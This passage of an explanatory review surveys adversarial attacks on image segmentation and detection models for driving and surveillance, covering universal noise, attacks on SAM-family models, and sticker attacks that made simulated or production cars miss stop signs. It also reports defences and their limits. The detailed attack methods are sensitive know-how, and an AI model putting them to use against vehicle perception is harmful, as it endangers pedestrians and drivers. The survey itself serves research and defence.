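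Zolfi and colleagues obtained these figures in a laboratory, with a webcam pointed at a computer screen that showed driving videos. They also tested a Tesla Model X, but with plain coloured sheets over its camera instead of the optimised sticker. With a cyan sheet, the car's display showed a red traffic light as green, and with a red sheet the car failed to detect a stop sign. In the laboratory, such sheets made the detector miss over 90% of stop signs but also more than 80% of everything else, so the effect was barely specific to stop signs. Zolfi and colleagues did not try to hide pedestrians, the class that Teli and Oh found most resistant to digital noise.

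### Training a model to resist universal noise

Mummadi and colleagues developed a defence based on adversarial training. In standard adversarial training, the defender computes a new perturbation for every training image at each step and trains the model to give the right answer despite it. This makes the model harder to fool, but usually lowers its accuracy on clean images.

Standard adversarial training prepares a model for a stronger attacker than one who uses universal noise. Suppose pattern A causes a loss of 4 on the first of two images and 0 on the second, while pattern B does the reverse. An attacker who can choose a pattern for each image causes an average loss of 4, but one who must use the same pattern on both causes only 2. A defender worried only about universal perturbations may therefore give up accuracy to stop attacks that require a different pattern for each image.

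The ideal would be to compute a new universal perturbation at every training step, but that takes far too long. Mummadi and colleagues compromised by dividing each batch of images into small groups and computing one perturbation for each group. They called this shared adversarial training. With s as the number of images in a group and ρ as the average loss under the worst perturbation of each kind, the three cases are in the order

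$$\rho_{\text{universal}} \;\le\; \rho_{\text{shared}}^{(s)} \;\le\; \rho_{\text{image-specific}}$$

A larger group brings the middle value closer to the universal one. The method needs no more computation than standard adversarial training, because the model processes the same number of images. The defender also recomputes the perturbations as the model changes, whereas earlier defences trained against a fixed set of universal patterns. Mummadi and colleagues suspected that models trained that way had learned to resist only the patterns in that set.

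On Cityscapes, they used groups of five images and repeated the 2017 attack that imposes a street in Mönchengladbach on every image. They counted the attack as successful when 95% of pixels matched the false scene, and searched for the smallest ε that achieved this. For the untargeted attack, they searched for the smallest ε that made 95% of pixels wrong.

| Training | IoU on clean images | ε for universal noise, false scene | ε for universal noise, no target | ε for image-specific noise |
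|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.3% | 19.9 | 8.5 | about 3 |
| Standard adversarial | about 45% | 62.5 | 25 | 11 |
| Shared adversarial | about 45% | 111.7 | 47.8 | 5.9 |

Shared training raised the noise needed to impose the false scene to 111.7 on a scale of 255, more than five times its original level. Noise that strong is plainly visible, and the false street dominates the perturbed image. Shared training also lowered IoU on clean images by about four percentage points, in a model that was already less accurate than the one Metzen and colleagues had attacked.

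Shared training gave only about half as much protection against image-specific noise as standard adversarial training did. Mummadi and colleagues' explanation is that an image-specific perturbation can add features of the false scene and weaken the edges of the real one. A universal perturbation mostly adds features, because it cannot erase edges whose positions the attacker doesn't know. Shared training therefore teaches the model to ignore added features.

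The values of ε in the table are the smallest that Mummadi and colleagues found, so a better attack might need less. They tested the universal attacks on only 16 images and did not include the dynamic target. The requirement that 95% of pixels change is also demanding, since an attacker could hide every pedestrian in a typical street scene by changing far fewer.

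## 2023 to 2026: newer segmentation models, video and tests of whole driving systems

Later segmentation models have also proved vulnerable to universal perturbations, although one of them, SAM2, withstood the first attacks researchers tried on it. It is less clear how often fooling a model leads to a wrong driving decision, because a driving system combines many frames before it acts.

### A stronger attack on street-scene models

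In *PB-UAP*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2024) attacked PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab, another family of networks that label every pixel. At ε = 10, their universal patterns cut mIoU on Cityscapes from 56–65% to 3–9%.

The attack pushes the network's output away from both the true labels and its output for the clean image. It also changes the image's low-frequency content, meaning its broad areas of light and colour. Song and colleagues reasoned that a network uses surrounding pixels to smooth out fine noise inside an object, so broader changes should do more damage. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, one version of PSPNet scored an mIoU of 10.5% under this attack, compared with 33.3% under the strongest of five earlier attacks.

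These results are weak evidence about better models. The networks date from 2015 to 2018 and, as trained for these tests, were no more accurate than the one Metzen and colleagues attacked in 2017. The attack is also untargeted and ruins the whole segmentation, whereas the dynamic attack of 2017 tried to remove the pedestrians and keep the rest.

### SAM and the unknown prompt

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes a point or a box as a prompt and outputs a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the indicated object, without naming the object's class. An attacker therefore has no class labels to work with and doesn't know which object the user will indicate.

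*DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) deals with the unknown prompt by running SAM on each training image with ten random prompts and merging the masks. SAM gives each pixel a score, positive inside the object and negative outside it. The attack pushes the scores of object pixels towards −1 and those of background pixels towards +1. It also alters fine texture while preserving broad shapes, because earlier work had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape. *PB-UAP*, by several of the same researchers, takes the opposite approach.

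At ε = 10, a pattern computed from 100 Cityscapes images reduced SAM's mIoU on 2,000 test images from 50.7% to 0.07% with point prompts, and from 64.6% to 0.33% with box prompts. Patterns computed from three other datasets reduced mIoU on the same images to 9.2% or less. The least successful combination, box prompts on everyday photographs, lowered mIoU from 79.0% to 27.4%.

### SAM2 and its memory

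SAM2 extends SAM to video. The user indicates an object in the first frame, and SAM2 follows it through the rest. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested DarkSAM on both models with two video datasets. DarkSAM cut SAM's mIoU by 98% of its original value but SAM2's by only 22%.

SAM2 finds an object in a video frame by combining that frame with the user's prompt and features from recent frames, both of which it keeps in memory. Zhou and colleagues found that perturbing a single frame in the middle of a video left the segmentation largely intact, but perturbing the frames whose features were in memory made it noticeably worse.

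Their own attack, UAP-SAM2, therefore targets the memory as well. Let E(x) be the features that SAM2 extracts from frame x, and let N be the number of frames. One part of the attack tries to lower the average similarity between consecutive perturbed frames:

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\cos\big(E(x_i+\delta),\,E(x_{i+1}+\delta)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The pattern δ is the same in every frame, but lowering the average cosine makes the remembered features less useful for the next frame. Two other terms push object pixels towards being classified as background and move each frame's features away from those of the clean frame. To work on unknown prompts, the attack divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each.

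UAP-SAM2 reduced mIoU from an average above 76% to between 28% and 52% on three versions of SAM2 and three video datasets. This loss is serious but much less severe than SAM's near-total failure.

Memory probably explains only part of SAM2's resistance. A universal pattern appears in every frame, so it also affects the frames SAM2 remembers, unlike in the single-frame test. Zhou and colleagues also recomputed DarkSAM for SAM2 and tested it on individual frames, with no earlier frames to remember. SAM2 still reached a mIoU of 53% to 64% with point prompts. UAP-SAM2 did about equal damage on videos and single frames, where patterns computed with point prompts left an average mIoU of 41.6% and 41.3%, respectively. Zhou and colleagues mention SAM2's architecture and more varied training data as other possible reasons for its resistance.

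### SAM3 and its test for presence

SAM3 also accepts a short noun phrase, such as "red car", and segments every object that matches it. It first estimates whether the frame contains any such object. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvPCS, an attack that mainly targets this estimate.

SAM3 computes a presence score r for the whole frame, along with more local scores, and converts each to a probability as 1/(1 + e<sup>−r</sup>). AdvPCS pushes all of these scores towards about −4.6, which corresponds to a 1% probability that the object is present. It does this for text, point and box prompts together. For each type, it chooses the wording, point or box to which SAM3 responds most strongly, on the assumption that a pattern that defeats these prompts will also defeat easier ones. A further term disturbs the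 memory that SAM3 inherited from SAM2.

The table gives SAM3's mIoU at ε = 10. The rows for points and boxes are averages over three datasets that Zhou and colleagues did not use to compute the pattern.

| Prompt | Video, clean | Video, attacked | Single frames, clean | Single frames, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 68.5% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 0.1% |
| Point | 74.7% | 7.5% | 73.8% | 0.4% |
| Box | 83.9% | 35.3% | 87.6% | 5.4% |

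Across all the video tests, mIoU fell from 77.7% to 18.3%. Text prompts failed completely, perhaps because a phrase gives SAM3 no location to use if it predicts that the object is absent. Box prompts, which do give a location, were the most robust. They were also much more robust on video than on single frames, which suggests that memory still offers some protection.

SAM3 does not seem more resistant than SAM2. When Zhou and colleagues recomputed UAP-SAM2 for SAM3, the attack lowered the average on the same video tests to 29.8%.

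The papers on SAM2 and SAM3 both tried to defend the model by removing some of its parameters, or by corrupting the image with spatter or altered colour saturation to mask the pattern. Neither of these simple defences helped much. On SAM3, the strongest corruption lowered clean mIoU from about 70% to 40%, while attacked mIoU stayed below 15%. Neither paper tested adversarial training, which had made an older segmentation model harder to attack with universal noise in 2018.

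### Hiding everything from a fixed camera

*Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) attacks Mask R-CNN on video from fixed surveillance cameras. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN by also outputting a mask for each object. The attack aims to make the model miss every object while keeping most of the changes in the background, where they look less suspicious.

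They used a low-rank pattern. For each colour, the pattern is a grid of numbers A with one entry per pixel, and any such grid is a sum of simple layers:

$$A = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each layer multiplies a vertical profile u by a horizontal profile v, and σ sets its strength. The rank is the number of layers. At 960 × 440 pixels, one layer needs 960 + 440 = 1,400 profile values, compared with 422,400 for an unrestricted grid. The attack penalises the sum of the strengths, which drives many of them to zero. This produces a regular pattern across the scene instead of specks that trail behind moving objects.

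On PETS2009, a set of surveillance videos of pedestrians, Jacob and colleagues' attack reduced the number of boxes the detector output to 6% of the original. On webcam clips of a crossroads in Michigan, it reduced the number to 19%. The best rival low-rank attack reduced it to 63% and 34%, respectively. With a single layer per colour, Jacob and colleagues' attack reduced it to 45% and 42%.

These figures may overstate what an attacker could achieve. Jacob and colleagues computed each pattern from a clip's frames and counted boxes over the whole clip, and describe no separate test frames. An attacker who wants to hide a future intruder has only earlier footage to compute the pattern from. The method also assumes that the camera doesn't move, so it does not apply directly to a car's camera.

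### Detecting an attack from the model's uncertainty

A system that can't prevent an attack may still be able to detect it. In 2023, Maag and Fischer built a detector that looks for unusual uncertainty in a segmentation model's output. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this idea on five networks, including two transformers, all with clean mIoU between 77% and 82% on Cityscapes.

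One version of the detector averages three measures of uncertainty and the probability of each class over all pixels. A simple classifier then uses these averages to classify the image as clean or perturbed. Maag and colleagues trained it on clean images and on images perturbed by one attack, then tested it on other attacks, including the static and dynamic universal attacks from 2017.

The best accuracy averaged 89.36% over all attacks and networks, again assuming an attacker who does not know the detector. That may be too low for a car to rely on. If the errors fell equally on clean and perturbed images, a camera recording 30 frames per second would cause about three false alarms a second. A system could reduce these by waiting for several suspicious frames in a row, but its warnings would come later.

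### From missed detections to missed stops

An attack may not change what a car does, even if it goes undetected. Two studies led by Ningfei Wang examined this for traffic signs, using visible printed patterns instead of faint noise.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three published attacks. They placed the signs at the roadside and filmed them along the driving direction from 45 to 4 metres away. They then measured how often four detectors found the signs in each of nine distance ranges. Next, they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. The simulated car had its own tracking, planning and control software, so it could respond to the remaining detections as a real car would.

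None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line at 25 to 35 mph, speeds at which it stopped reliably for a clean sign. The main reason was the tracker, which keeps track of an object through a few missed frames. The tracker in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, drops an object only after six misses in a row. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the detector YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames under attack. The chance that six given frames in this range are all misses is 0.096<sup>6</sup>, or less than one in a million.

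Average success rates hide this problem. The highest was 71.2%, for an attack on YOLOv2. But YOLOv2 could not detect a clean sign beyond 20 metres, and it missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time over the same nine distance ranges, so the attack added less than five percentage points.

What matters is whether the attack works at the distance where the car must start to brake. With speed v and deceleration a, the braking distance is

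$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 35 mph this is about 20 metres for hard braking at 6 m/s², and 36 metres for gentler braking at 3.4 m/s². The original attack on YOLOv5 worked well only at long range, as the first row of this table shows:

| Frames in which YOLOv5 missed the sign | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 30–35 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0% | 0.3% | 11.8% | 51.6% | 96.1% |
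| Redesigned attack | 4.3% | 47.2% | 93.4% | 99.7% | 100% |

The original attack caused no stop-sign violations at 35 mph when the simulated car could brake hard, under the tracker settings of either Apollo or Autoware, another driving system. When braking was gentler, the car ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware's. The finding that the published attacks had no effect therefore depended partly on how hard the car could brake.

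Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for distances from the point where the detector first finds a clean sign down to the braking distance. They also corrected how often the computation used each sign size, since earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. As a car approaches at constant speed, the number of frames showing the sign at a given width is therefore proportional to 1/s², so widths near 50 pixels occur four times as often as widths near 100 pixels.

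The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the stop sign in 80% of trials at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. At 25 mph, where the car can stop in a shorter distance, the attack succeeded in only 10% of trials, even after a further adjustment.

Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs. Wang and colleagues digitally added an existing adversarial T-shirt pattern to real footage of a person and used the resulting detection rates in the simulator. Averaged over three detectors and three speeds, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one.

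Some later work on attacks against driving systems has not measured the car's behaviour. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed a visible patch using two detectors together so that it would transfer to others. It lowered the average mAP of three detectors on everyday photographs to 28.3%, compared with 54.2% for a plain grey patch. They also put patches on trucks in a driving simulator, but measured only the detectors' output.

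### Stickers on signs and four production cars

In the second study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the same three attacks on four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They computed the stickers on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, without access to the cars' own software. They then drove each car at 5 mph towards stop signs or 25 mph speed limit signs on a rooftop car park. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, so the study did not test whether a car would brake.

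Only 2 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker worked (6.67%), but those two worked in all three runs. The average success rate in the original papers' tests of transfer between models was 51.6%. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car on the road. Both successful stickers in the later study also affected only one car, and only its recognition of stop signs, so success on one vehicle is weak evidence that an attack will work on others.

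Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars remember a sign until they pass its position. In one test they showed a sign for a single second, hid it for a minute and then drove on, and these cars still registered it. Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p in each of n distance ranges, independently of the others. The chances of success over the whole approach are then

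$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

because the attacker must hide a real sign every time but needs the car to see a false one only once. With nine ranges, hiding a sign 90% of the time in each gives an overall success rate of only 39%. Faking one just 10% of the time in each gives 61%.

Memory doesn't explain all the failures, though. No sticker worked on the one car without it, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Poor transfer to unknown models probably mattered at least as much.

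This kind of memory also suits signs better than pedestrians, because signs stay in place. Pedestrians may step into the road, so the car has to keep detecting them.
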